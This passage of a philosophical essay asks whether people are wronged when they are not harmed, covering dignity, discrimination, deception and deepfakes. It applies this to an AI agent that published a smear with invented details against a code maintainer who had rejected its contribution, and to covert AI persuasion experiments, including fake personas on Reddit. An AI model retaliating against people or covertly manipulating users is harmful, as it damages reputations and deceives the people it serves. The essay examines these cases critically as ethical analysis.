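In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends hate speech laws as a way to protect dignity, by which he means a person's standing in society as an equal. Someone with this standing can go into a shop or walk down the street without wondering whether the people there will accept them. They can take this for granted only as long as others visibly uphold it. Posters urging shopkeepers not to serve a minority weaken that assurance, and people who agree with the posters learn from them that others do too. Waldron insists that this is different from offence, which is an effect on feelings. He doesn't want the law to protect people from offence.

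Waldron therefore asks whether an act undermines someone's public standing as an equal. A thick-skinned member of the minority loses the same assurance of that standing as a sensitive one, and so still has a complaint. But as the title of his book suggests, Waldron is closer to the harm theorists than Darwall is, because he thinks the person loses something worth having whether or not they feel the loss. A private insult, or a poster that everyone ignores, may not take that standing away.

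Deborah Hellman's *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) argues that sorting people is wrong when it demeans them by conveying that they are unworthy of equal concern, which a minimum age for driving does not do. Whether an act demeans someone depends on what it means in a particular society with a particular history, not on what the actor intends or how the other person feels. A rule that sends black passengers to the back of the bus demeans even a passenger who likes sitting there.

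Hellman also thinks that demeaning someone takes a degree of power or status. A boss can demean an employee by sneering at her, but if she sneers at him, she only insults him. Hellman's test is therefore narrower than Hampton's. It easily covers an unmoved target of low status, but may not cover one who holds most of the power.

### Discrimination that leaves nobody worse off

Slavny and Parr (2015), in *Harmless Discrimination*, use invented cases to test the link between wrongs and harm. They argue against Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who holds that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because it makes people worse off than they would have been in some suitable alternative.

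Lippert-Rasmussen himself raised a case that challenges this view. The head of a German university in the 1930s refuses to promote a Jewish employee, who emigrates to the United States as a result and ends up much better off. A harm theorist could reply that the head had every reason to expect a bad outcome, and that his decision contributed to a persecution that did enormous harm. The theorist could also argue that the employee's life in America should be compared with his life in a world where nobody went on to discriminate against him, rather than with life in Nazi Germany.

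Slavny and Parr designed their next case to block all of these replies. Helen, an admissions officer at Cambridge, rejects applicants with dark skin because she dislikes being around them. She believes it would be wrong to harm them, so she uses her connections to get each of them a place at Oxford. These are extra places, so nobody else loses out, and the applicants don't mind which university they attend. If Helen couldn't arrange this, she wouldn't reject them. She also hides it so well that it encourages no one else to discriminate.

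A harm theorist could still say that the rejection harmed the applicants and that Oxford made up for it. In another version, Helen therefore rejects nobody and only gives these applicants the extra option of Oxford, hoping they will take it. In yet another, they prefer Oxford, so she does them a favour. Slavny and Parr also imagine a man whose firm is voting on whether to appoint a woman. He votes against her because of her skin colour, knowing that his colleagues have already agreed to appoint her and that his vote will change nothing.

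Slavny and Parr think Helen and the voter both act wrongly because of their reasons. Each treats skin colour as a reason to keep someone away, and so fails to respect that person as an equal. Slavny and Parr point out that people can tell Helen is doing wrong before they hear what happens to the applicants. It would have been worse if she had left them with no university place, but her reasons would have been wrong either way.

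They also consider the reply that an affront to dignity is a harm even if nobody feels it. They allow that some unfelt harms may exist, for instance when a philosopher has lost interest in her manuscript and a colleague destroys it. But they argue that if every disrespectful motive counts as a harm, the harm-based view has simply absorbed the rival views.

The voter example is more convincing than the last versions of the Helen example. Many readers will think that Helen's motive is vile but that an applicant with an extra offer from Oxford has nothing to complain about. Scanlon and Judith Jarvis Thomson, among others, deny that intentions in themselves generally make acts wrong, though Scanlon allows that racial discrimination may be an exception. Slavny and Parr reply that this general denial has strange results. If a gang will kill a woman's family unless she robs a post office, and she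 robs it purely for the thrill, the denial implies that she acts permissibly. This example supports the claim that motives can make an act wrong, but it doesn't show whom the act wrongs. To conclude that Helen wrongs the applicants, one must also accept that people owe one another decent motives as well as decent treatment.

### Deception and the chance to say no

Someone may be unmoved by an insult because they see it for what it is, but the target of a successful deception stays calm because they don't notice it. Christine Korsgaard, in her work on Kant, argues that the victim of a lie cannot agree to what the liar is doing, because the lie works only while the victim doesn't know about it. Even someone who would happily have agreed had no opportunity to do so. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people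 reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving them.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* reports that the team used dozens of accounts. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that they posted more than a thousand comments, under identities that included a trauma counsellor and a survivor of sexual assault. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* adds that the AI looked for personal details about the people it was answering and tailored its replies accordingly. The researchers read every comment before it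 was posted, so this was not an AI agent acting alone, and there is little doubt about who was responsible.

The forum's moderators told its members about the experiment in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' defence that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. A university spokeswoman confirmed to The Washington Post (2025) that an ethics committee had reviewed the project the year before. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but it described the risks, "e.g. trauma etc.", as minimal and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

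The university's response was about harm, and so were some of the criticisms. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, said that manipulating people without their consent was not low-risk and had in fact done harm. But the moderators also objected that the team had never asked them and had manipulated members instead of just observing them. That objection would hold even if no member had been harmed. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias similarly wrote that the researchers had failed to do right by people they might have manipulated. Their criticism did not depend on proof that anyone had changed their mind.

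A reader who commented under the Retraction Watch article saw no problem, arguing that any effect came from the words and not their source, and that everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym anyway. This is fair for some comments, since an argument for a carbon tax is equally good whoever writes it, and members had asked people to argue with them. It doesn't work for the comments in which an account claimed to be a survivor of sexual assault. People give such a comment weight because they believe the writer lived through what it describes. This testimony was invented, and members had not agreed to that by inviting arguments.

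Concealment may not have been necessary for studying AI persuasion in general. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes experiments in which people discussed conspiracy theories with an AI. When the researchers told participants in advance that the AI would try to persuade them, their belief still fell by about 9 points, and the warning had no detectable effect. Instructing the AI to argue without facts clearly made it less persuasive. Unlike the forum's members, these participants knew they were talking to an AI, so the Zurich team could not have answered its own question in quite this way. But the result makes the team's claim of necessity a weaker defence of studying AI persuasion covertly.

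### Whether a tiny effect makes the wrong smaller

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion over eight weeks by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points.

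Participants in an experiment may agree to some concealment, so a company that does the same thing to its paying customers is a clearer case. An average shift of one point suggests that most customers will think what they would have thought anyway. If the wrong lies in the change of opinion, the company has wronged very few people, and only slightly.

But the company has deceived its customers, who thought they were using a neutral assistant when, for eight weeks, the company was using it to try to change their minds. That deception succeeded completely even with customers who weren't persuaded. Similarly, a lawyer who secretly takes instructions from the other side betrays her client even if this doesn't change the outcome of the case. The open conversation had roughly ten times the effect, yet people who knew the chatbot was meant to persuade them had far less to complain about. So the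 size of the effect is a poor measure of whether anyone was wronged.

Whether covert persuasion succeeds can still affect how serious the wrong is. A campaign that reliably turned people against their own convictions would be much worse than one that accomplished almost nothing, just as a lie that ruins someone is worse than a lie that fails. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most research on AI persuasion measures whether attitudes change and leaves aside whether people regard the outreach as legitimate. In their own experiment, they asked 1,800 people in the United States and Britain about legitimacy directly. Such surveys can't decide whether covert persuasion is wrong, but they do measure how people judge the treatment itself.

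### Sexual deepfakes that their subject never sees

A sexual deepfake is an AI-generated image or video that shows a real person in a sexual scene that never took place. As with the undiscovered assault, the person may never learn of it. But nobody has touched the person's body, and philosophers disagree much more about such cases.

Carl Öhman described this difficulty in 2020 as the "pervert's dilemma". Most people would condemn a man who makes a deepfake of a colleague for his own use, but would not condemn him for fantasising about her. If he never shows anyone the video, it is hard to see how it affects her more than the fantasy would. Öhman's solution is to consider the part deepfakes play in the degradation of women generally, rather than the single case alone. This resembles Hellman's appeal to social meaning. Öhman's solution explains why the practice is objectionable better than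 it explains why the colleague herself has a complaint.

Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins do identify such a complaint, at least when the maker puts the video online. In *Deepfake Pornography and the Ethics of Non-Veridical Representations* (2023), they argue that people have a right that others not tamper with their social identity. They base this right on people's interest in having some control over their relations with others. A stranger who has watched the video meets the woman on terms she had no part in setting, even if she never finds out why he behaves oddly. Story and Jenkins are less sure about a video that its maker keeps to himself, which they find worrying but perhaps not objectionable in itself.

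Darwall's idea of standing suggests one difference between the private video and the fantasy. People can hardly claim authority over one another's imaginations, but the colleague could reasonably demand that the man not feed her photographs into a program to make a video he could post the next day. Part of that demand concerns the risk of a leak, which is separate from disrespect. If he deletes the video at once and nobody could have recovered it, the case against him is weaker, though she might still object to his using her photographs this way. Adrienne de Ruiter's *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021) gives weight to whether the person would object to the portrayal, and on that approach he is not excused by the fact that she doesn't know about it.

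### The objection that dignity is vague

In *Dignity Is a Useless Concept* (2003), the bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued that appeals to dignity in medical ethics mean no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy. She may be right about the word, but this barely weakens the theories discussed here, because Hampton, Darwall, Waldron and Hellman each explain what they mean, and their tests would give the same results without the word "dignity".

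Sceptics have more reason to worry that these theories protect people from offence under another name. Waldron and Hellman say feelings are not the test. But if an act's meaning depends on how a society understands it, someone has to decide what that understanding is, and the people who feel most insulted will have strong views. Scanlon says discrimination is objectionable when its victims can reasonably attribute an offensive meaning to it, which excludes wild interpretations but leaves a lot to judgment about what is reasonable. The problem is worse for new kinds of act, such as a public attack by an AI agent, which lacks the settled meaning that spitting has had for centuries. Some of the people who commented on Shambaugh's case, for example, took the agent's side.

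Hampton's theory is the most open to the objection that it merely restates the verdict that someone was wronged. She argues that an act denies a person's value by disregarding an entitlement. But to know whether the farmhand is entitled not to be spat on, one must already know whether spitting on him would wrong him. Her theory therefore can't be used on its own to identify wrongs. It can still explain what a wrongdoer does besides breaking a rule, and why an apology should reaffirm the victim's worth.

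The charge that these theories only repeat people's existing verdicts is less plausible against the four as a group, because their verdicts differ. Hellman's answer depends on who has more power, and Darwall's doesn't. Waldron requires a threat to someone's public standing, but a lie told in private can fail Darwall's test. The idea of equal status is still imprecise, and Slavny and Parr concede that their own theory still has to explain it. But harm theorists haven't agreed on a definition of harm either.

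### Applying the theories to the attack on Shambaugh

The agent's post both insulted and smeared Shambaugh. In the passages he reproduces, the agent imagined him asking "what's my value?" now that software could do his work, and accused him of protecting a "little fiefdom". In a second post, the agent listed what it had learned, including that "Research is weaponizable" and that blog posts permanently document bad behaviour.

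Darwall's theory gives the clearest reason to think that the agent wronged Shambaugh. The agent complained that he had turned its code away because it was an AI, and it asked people to judge code on its merits. Putting that complaint to him would have been fine, however angry or mistaken it was, because a complaint treats the other person as someone who can answer for his decision. But the agent also searched his history for material to shame him with, which gave him a reason to fear the consequences of refusing but no reason to think the refusal was wrong. Shambaugh had standing to demand a retraction for that, even though he found the post funny.

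On Hampton's view, whether the post wronged the man depends on how one reads it. Calling him insecure and hypocritical lowers his reputation, but people can think badly of his character and still accept that he matters as much as anyone else. The better argument is that he had a right that no one publish invented details about him as fact, and that the agent publicly disregarded that right. If so, the post denied his value in Hampton's sense even though it never called him worthless.

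Waldron's account gives Shambaugh much less ground for complaint. The post didn't suggest that people like him should be shut out of ordinary life, and his standing as an equal was never seriously in doubt. That could change if such attacks became so common that volunteers expected one whenever they turned down code. The post probably doesn't meet Hellman's test either. Shambaugh had the power to accept or refuse the code, and the agent presented itself as the victim of discrimination. The agent would therefore have insulted someone with more power than it had, unless being able to research and publish faster than any person counts as a form of power.

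For Slavny and Parr, whether the attack wronged its target depends on the reasons behind it. If the operator directed it, those reasons were a person's and might well have been contemptuous. If the agent acted unprompted, the answer depends on whether it can have reasons of the relevant kind.

The false details didn't deceive Shambaugh, who knew the truth about himself, but they could deceive readers. Story and Jenkins developed a right against tampering with a person's social identity with deepfakes in mind, but it applies just as well to a written smear. A stranger who believed the invented details would meet Shambaugh with a false idea of what he had done. His complaint is about what the agent told other people, so it doesn't depend on how he felt about it.

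## Can the AI agent do the wronging, or only the people behind it?

A roof tile that falls in a storm can kill a man, but it can't wrong him, because tiles have no duties. If MJ Rathbun has no duties either, it didn't wrong Shambaugh, whatever it posted. Some theories that locate a wrong in how someone treats the target also require the wrongdoer to hold the target in low regard, and software may not have attitudes toward anyone.

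The problem is worse when the target has lost nothing, because if nobody has wronged him either, he has nothing to complain of. A man injured by a tile has at least suffered a loss that other people can help make good. This difficulty arises only if the agent acted unprompted, which Shambaugh thinks is the most likely explanation. If the operator directed the attack, then the operator smeared Shambaugh, using the agent as a tool.

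### Whether a wrongdoer must be able to feel

Carissa Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that algorithms are not moral agents, meaning beings that can do right or wrong and answer for it. She imagines creatures that behave exactly as people do, giving to charity and betraying their friends, but feel nothing. Their effects on the world don't make them moral agents, since hurricanes have such effects too. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, and for Véliz a reason is something that matters to whoever acts on it. Nothing matters to a being without feelings. Its "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. Algorithms feel no ill will or contempt, so she thinks people with a grievance should seek redress from those who designed, deployed and were supposed to supervise the system.

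In one of her examples, a woman asks one of these zombies to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. The case closely resembles Darwall's man on the train, except that Darwall's demand doesn't depend on pain. To understand that demand, the man has to grasp that the other person has a say over their own foot, and it isn't obvious that this requires having felt pain. Véliz's argument is therefore more persuasive about cruelty than about harmless wrongs. She could reply that a being that cares about nothing can't care about anyone's authority either. This argument is better because it depends on caring in general, not on knowing what pain is like.

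Some of Véliz's evidence is out of date. In 2021 she wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that a chess program with moral objections to its work could at least shut itself down in protest. Today's models often refuse tasks on stated moral grounds and change what they do when a user argues with them, and the agent MJ Rathbun apologised publicly after people criticised it. But Véliz's zombies could, by definition, do all of this without feeling anything, so such behaviour can't refute her claim about feeling.

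Companies are a more serious counterexample. An oil company has no feelings, yet people say it wronged the villagers whose river it poisoned, and they expect it to apologise and pay compensation. A defender of Véliz can answer that the company's directors and staff have feelings, and that any moral understanding the company has comes from them. An AI agent has no members who could give it that understanding.

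### The comparison with companies

Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the comparison with companies favours the machines. Social scientists can't explain what some organisations do without treating them as agents with goals of their own, and List takes this as a reason to believe that they are agents. He says the same of sophisticated AI systems. But a cat has goals too, and nobody holds it responsible for killing a bird. For responsibility, List sets three conditions:

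- **Moral agency:** the entity can judge what is right and wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- **Knowledge:** it has, or can reasonably get, the information it needs to judge its options.
- **Control:** it can choose between those options.

A company can meet these conditions through its ethics committees and compliance procedures, which let outsiders challenge a decision and get reasons for it. List sees no reason in principle why an electronic system couldn't do the same, though he did not claim that any existing system did. He also warns against wishful reasoning, such as concluding that a hurricane is to blame for destroying a town because no human is much to blame.

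MJ Rathbun seems to come closer to meeting these conditions than the systems List had in mind. It accused Shambaugh of prejudice, which is a moral judgement, and it could look up what it needed to know. But it lacked the continuity that makes a company worth complaining to. According to its personality file, it woke up "fresh" in each session, with its files as its memory. The operator, in a statement reported by Shambaugh, also described switching between models from several providers, so one model may have written the attack and another the apology. A company keeps its assets, contracts and legal name even if it replaces all its staff, but MJ Rathbun had no assets with which to compensate anyone, and its account has since become inactive. List accepts that a responsible AI system might need money or insurance behind it, and without either, the agent could have given Shambaugh little except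 more text.

### Acting wrongly without being to blame

Véliz thinks that identifying something as a moral agent already treats it as responsible. Jen Semler's Oxford thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), which Véliz co-supervised, separates moral agency from responsibility. Semler gives the example of a child who punches a classmate. The punch is wrong, and adults don't call it wrong merely to train the child, since they would say the same about a child they will never meet. But they don't hold the child accountable as they would an adult. According to Semler, acting wrongly requires the capacity for intentional action and a grasp of moral concepts. Being responsible also requires the ability to respond to moral reasons and an understanding of how they fit together.

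A person can have a complaint against someone who is not fully to blame. Suzie's classmate has a complaint against her, for example, and a teacher may well make her apologise to him. If an AI agent were like Suzie, it could wrong Shambaugh without deserving punishment.

Semler doesn't think being like Suzie requires consciousness, a position she also defends in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025). But she denies that existing systems are like Suzie yet. She argues that they have no mental states, so they don't act intentionally, and that they have only minimal moral competence. List, by contrast, counts sophisticated AI systems as intentional agents, partly because treating them as agents helps explain what they do. Semler thinks existing systems aren't agents even on theories that count something as an agent when treating it as one explains its behavior well.

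Semler finished her thesis in January 2025, before agents like MJ Rathbun were common. MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of activity are hard to explain without saying that it was trying to get its code accepted, which favours List's view of agency. But pursuing a goal skilfully doesn't show that an agent understands what it owes the people in its way, so the evidence that MJ Rathbun had goals is much better than the evidence that it could wrong anyone.

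Even if an AI agent can't wrong anyone, the people behind it may have done so. Semler imagines a bank manager who puts a giraffe in charge of security. The giraffe takes some money, but it doesn't steal, because it doesn't understand what stealing is. The manager clearly did something wrong. A child in charge of welfare payments is a harder case. If the child distributes the money unfairly, that act is itself wrong, but nobody is accountable for it. Whoever appointed the child is still accountable for the appointment.

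### Responsibility gaps

Philosophers call this shortfall a responsibility gap. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot, in principle, predict what those machines will do, and so cannot fairly be held responsible for it. In 2007, Robert Sparrow argued that nobody can punish an autonomous weapon, and that punishing the officer who ordered its use may mean blaming him for something he couldn't control. Under List's definition, adapted from Johannes Himmelreich's, a gap occurs when an entity that can act but can't be responsible does something, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal person who had done the same thing would have been.

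Such gaps also occur without machines. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company's safety procedures were terrible, yet no individual was held legally responsible on a scale that matched the disaster. List thinks the company itself should have been held responsible.

Critics doubt that the gaps are as wide or as troubling as Matthias feared. List believes they are possible, but he rejects the idea that unpredictability alone excuses anyone. A man who lets off fireworks in a crowd can't predict whom they will hit, and that is why he shouldn't do it. Véliz objects to treating machines as candidates for blame, because this excuses people and encourages them to be reckless. This is a good reason to be careful about how people talk, but it doesn't show that machines can't be moral agents. Peter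 Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), asks when the gaps are supposed to occur and why they would be bad. People already accept that nobody is responsible for many accidents.

In a harmless case, there is no large loss that someone must answer for, but the target lacks an acknowledgement from someone who had a duty to treat him better. Whether the matplotlib case leaves such a gap depends on how much the operator was responsible for.

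### What the operator owed Shambaugh

According to List, people are responsible for an AI system's conduct only if they played certain roles, such as knowingly operating it, authorising it as its owner or designing it. If the agent acted unprompted, the operator didn't knowingly carry out the attack. But the operator owned the agent, had it set up a blog and post there often, and shaped at least part of its personality.

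How large a part the operator played is uncertain. Shambaugh describes two versions of the explanation he finds most likely. In one, the operator wrote the combative file, and the attack resulted predictably from negligence or apathy, though nobody intended it. In the other, the agent gradually rewrote the file itself. The spelling in "Your a scientific programming God!" suggests a human author, but many other lines resemble AI writing. The file also included an instruction to tell the user about any changes, so an attentive operator would probably have known about them.

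Employers often tell assistants to deal with letters themselves, but a human assistant can refuse to write a cruel letter, feel ashamed of having written one and answer for it later. MJ Rathbun's operator gave it a similar instruction, "you respond, dont ask me", and had also told it not to be an asshole. If Véliz and Semler are right, the operator was trusting it to deal with strangers when it could do none of those things in the relevant sense. So the less of a moral agent it was, the more its operator needed to watch it, and it would have taken only a few minutes to read any post that named a real person before it went up.

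The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data from leaking. These precautions were sensible and don't suggest bad intent. They show that the operator had thought about what the agent might do to the operator, but there is little sign of similar thought about what it might do to anyone else.

The operator may never have heard of Shambaugh before the attack, and whether exposing a stranger to such a risk wrongs him is a separate question. Shambaugh's complaint about what happened afterwards is much simpler, because the operator knew about the bad reactions yet kept the agent running for six more days and left the post online. Similarly, someone whose dog gets into a neighbour's garden may not have been careless, but if he hears about it and leaves the dog there for six days, he wrongs the neighbour, whether or not dogs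 are moral agents.

Shambaugh suspects that the operator didn't stop the experiment because they wanted to see how it would turn out. If so, the operator was using him as material for the experiment, which is disrespectful even to someone who finds it funny. This is a guess about an anonymous person's motives, and panic at a story that had gone viral might explain the delay just as well. But panic doesn't explain leaving invented details online. At the very least, the operator owed Shambaugh a prompt correction and a proper apology, and Shambaugh thought the apology he got was half-hearted.

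The case against OpenClaw's makers and the model developers is weaker. OpenClaw's default personality file includes an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, so changes in its personality were easy to foresee. The developers' models produced the attack without any sign of the elaborate tricks people usually use to get around safety training. Both OpenClaw's makers and the developers could have expected that someone would leave a combative agent unsupervised. But neither knew of Shambaugh, and because the operator switched between providers, no one company could see everything the agent was doing. Nobody has said publicly which model wrote the post, so Shambaugh can't tell which developer to complain to.

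### Words that nobody meant

Suppose the operator had been careful and had then spent those six days unconscious in hospital. Some theories suggest that the post could still have wronged Shambaugh, because it meant the same thing whoever or whatever wrote it.

We can test this idea by imagining a printing fault that puts a butcher's photograph above a newspaper caption about a convicted thief. Readers conclude that the butcher is the thief, and his reputation suffers just as it would from a deliberate lie. But nobody has called him a thief. He has a complaint against the newspaper if its editors were careless about their machinery, or once they learn of the mistake and do nothing.

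On Hellman's theory, an act can demean someone whatever the actor intends, but it must still be somebody's act. The acts in her examples belong to people and institutions. A bus company's seating rule, for instance, demeans black passengers even if its current managers feel no contempt, because the company still enforces the rule.

The agent's post differs somewhat from the printing fault because it was a connected argument against a particular man, and some readers accepted it as one. Its public meaning explains what was bad about it and why he could reasonably want it taken down, but doesn't establish that anyone had a duty to take it down. In the actual case, the operator had that duty.

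### A claim to someone answerable

Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), identifies a complaint that depends on the AI system *not* being a moral agent. She considers a judge who lets an AI system decide a prison sentence and a doctor who lets one decide a treatment. Even if the system always reaches the conclusion that human experts would have reached, Susienka thinks the defendant and the patient lose something, because nobody has faced what the decision means for their lives and taken responsibility for it. She calls doing so "bearing the moral weight" and argues that recognition respect requires it. In her view, an AI system can't do it because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability.

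Her argument applies to harmless cases, since the sentence may be exactly right and the defendant may not mind. She concludes that people have a right to a human decision in some contexts. A person's sign-off on the system's output may not be enough. She quotes Karen Yeung's warning that the people who sign off risk becoming "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a system they only partly control.

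Many defendants would reasonably prefer an unbiased machine to a prejudiced judge. Susienka allows for this and says that people who want an AI judge need not be denied one. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler argues that there are grounds for reserving certain decisions for humans even if developers build AI systems that meet every standard test of moral agency except consciousness. Such systems would still differ from people in moral status and in feeling, so progress in AI would not necessarily remove the complaint.

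Susienka's argument is difficult to apply to Shambaugh because she limits it to high-stakes decisions, and mainly to people who already have duties to one another, such as a doctor and her patient. The operator had no such role in Shambaugh's life, and the agent didn't decide anything about him. Shambaugh was the one making a decision, and matplotlib's rule that a human must understand each contribution already required someone to be answerable.

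Her argument doesn't seem to extend well to public accusations, where it would imply that whoever accuses a named person should be there to defend the charge or withdraw it. Many people criticise others anonymously online, and a truthful whistleblower doesn't wrong her employer by hiding her name. The lack of an answerable author makes a false accusation harder to put right, but it doesn't seem to be what makes it wrong. In the matplotlib case, the operator's own conduct is a much firmer basis for complaint.

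### How people blame machines

Véliz fears that people will blame the machine and forget the people behind it. Researchers have studied how people assign blame, but *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) points out that these results can't settle whether a machine deserves it.

Stuart and Kneer recruited 614 people in the United States and kept 513 after checks on attention and speed. Each read one version of a story about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot with AI "who can take his own decisions", and either knew about the pollution or didn't. Either a dry season left many local people seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered. Participants rated how wrong the action was, and how much blame Jarvis deserved, on seven-point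 scales.

Whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot made no significant overall difference to how wrong people thought the action was, although the researchers had expected people to go easier on the company than on the human, and easiest on the robot. What Jarvis knew mattered most, accounting for about 19% of the variation in wrongness ratings that the other factors left unexplained, compared with about 2% for whether anyone fell ill. Participants weighed knowledge and harm in much the same way for a robot as for a person.

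This is some evidence that people don't tie wrongness closely to harm. But the story called the robot "he" and said that he made his own decisions, which encourages readers to treat him as a person. Rating an action as wrong is also different from saying that it wronged someone in particular.

*Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (Banks, 2025) shows that people use the word "bad" for more than moral wrongs. Banks interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts and showed them invented chats in which an AI system misbehaved. In one, it told someone who had had a rough day that people might find them exhausting to be around. Sixteen of the 28 called this bad behaviour, while 25 said the same of a chat in which the AI gave absurd advice about structuring a paper. In both cases, many complained that the system hadn't done what the user asked, as they might complain about a broken printer. Semler likewise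 says that computers can do "the wrong thing" without committing a moral wrong.

Seventeen of Banks's participants also brought up the people who misuse AI, without being prompted. One told her that "the worst parts of ChatGPT are the humans behind it". The sample was small and leaned liberal, and Banks was collecting ideas about bad behaviour, so her numbers can't be generalised to the wider public.

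Other findings are mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with stories based on publicised AI failures. When the AI in a story broke a moral rule, people judged it more harshly, but their view of the organisation, programmers and users behind it didn't worsen in the same way, much as Véliz feared. Studies of self-driving cars disagree about whether people blame automated drivers more or less than human ones. The 2026 study has mock jurors divide fault, first with the AI as an option and then without it, to see where its share goes.

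The experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) give less support to the idea that people divide a fixed amount of blame. Adding the developer to the story didn't significantly change how participants rated the AI relative to the human user on causation, blame or foreseeability. Average blame for the developer also stayed high across versions of the story, at about 78 and 82. So people can blame a machine without excusing its makers, though in some settings they apparently do excuse them.

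### Finding the owner

Anyone who blames an AI agent's operator still has to identify that operator. A pedestrian knocked down by a hit-and-run driver has a complaint even if the police never identify the driver, but unless they do, she can't demand an explanation or an apology. If an AI agent's target has lost nothing, an explanation or an apology may be all the target can demand.

Shambaugh's investigation shows how much detective work could establish in 2026. He examined the agent's activity log and compared the agent's posts with the operator's statement. The statement had spelling mistakes, a rambling structure and curly apostrophes, while the posts had straight apostrophes and the usual signs of AI text. These differences suggested that the two had different authors, and that someone had drafted the statement in a word processor. But he couldn't use them to identify that person or prove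 that the statement was true. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record.

The AISI incident was different because the operator was a government body that investigated and published its mistakes. Demir had argued with two invented people, but he later learned whose agent had invented them. He could take a complaint to AISI, while Shambaugh could only write to an anonymous correspondent who might stop replying.

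*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier linked to information about it, partly so that investigators would know whom to contact after an incident. List discusses Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's idea of an "ethical black box", which would record a machine's internal states, much like a flight recorder. A black box might have shown whether the operator ordered the attack, but not who the operator was. An identifier might have led to the operator's name if sites like GitHub had required one and somebody had checked it.

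List would go further and allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they or their legal representatives were fit to be held responsible. An agent that fixes bugs and writes a blog would probably not have counted as high-stakes until it attacked someone.

Tracing also has downsides for operators who have done nothing wrong, or whose agents have merely annoyed someone. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but didn't publish them, because he didn't think a witch hunt would be productive. A tracing system could likewise let a platform hold an operator's name privately and pass on complaints.

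## How much does the target's calm settle?

An operator who has come forward, as MJ Rathbun's did, can still point out that the target is fine. The Roman philosopher Seneca went much further in the first century AD. In his dialogue *On the Constancy of the Wise Person* (titled *On the Firmness of the Wise Person* in the Standard Ebooks translation), he defends the Stoic doctrine that nobody can injure or insult a wise person. Yet he also thought that people act unjustly when they try.

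### Seneca's invulnerable sage

Seneca was answering his friend Serenus, who was indignant about the treatment of Cato, a senator famous for his integrity. When Cato spoke against a law, a mob tore off his toga, hustled him away from the speakers' platform and spat on him. Seneca told Serenus to worry about the republic, because Cato himself was safe.

Seneca reasons that to suffer an injury is to suffer something bad. For a Stoic, only wickedness is really bad for anyone, and a mob can't make a good man wicked by spitting on him. Seneca adds that every injury takes something away from its victim. A wise person counts only his virtue as his own, and he can't lose it through bad luck because he didn't get it by luck. Seneca accepts that wise people feel blows, bereavement and the ruin of their country, but he won't call any of these an injury.

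All of this depends on the Stoic view of what is good, and one of Seneca's own examples shows how hard that view is to accept. When King Demetrius captured the Greek city of Megara, the enemy plundered the philosopher Stilbo's property and assaulted his daughters. Demetrius asked Stilbo whether he had lost anything. Stilbo said no, because he carried all his property with him. Seneca presents this as a triumph, but few readers today will accept that the assault on his daughters was no loss to Stilbo, and it was certainly a loss to them. An operator can hardly use the argument unless he also believes that money, safety and a good name, including his own, are worth nothing.

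One argument in the dialogue doesn't depend on Stoicism. Seneca says that someone can do an injury that nobody receives. A poisoner is a criminal even if the food neutralises the poison, and a brigand is still a brigand if his sword catches in his victim's clothes. So although the sage loses nothing, his attacker is as guilty as if he had harmed him. The sage may even punish him, "not because he has received an injury, but because they have done one", and to stop him from doing it again.

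This leaves it unclear whether the sage has a complaint of his own. Seneca is inconsistent about it. A chapter after the poisoner, he says that nobody can even do an injury to a wise person. He also admired Cato for ignoring a blow to the face instead of pardoning it, which suggests he thought pardoning would concede too much.

Seneca has a separate argument about insults that applies well to software, though it works better for the insults in the agent's post than for the smear. Infants hit their parents and spit on them, but nobody calls this an insult, because an infant can't show contempt. Shambaugh reacted similarly when he was amused to see a young AI agent get angry. But the post also persuaded some of its readers that he was a hypocrite, and an infant's slap has no such effect on a parent's reputation.

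### What "it's fine" can mean

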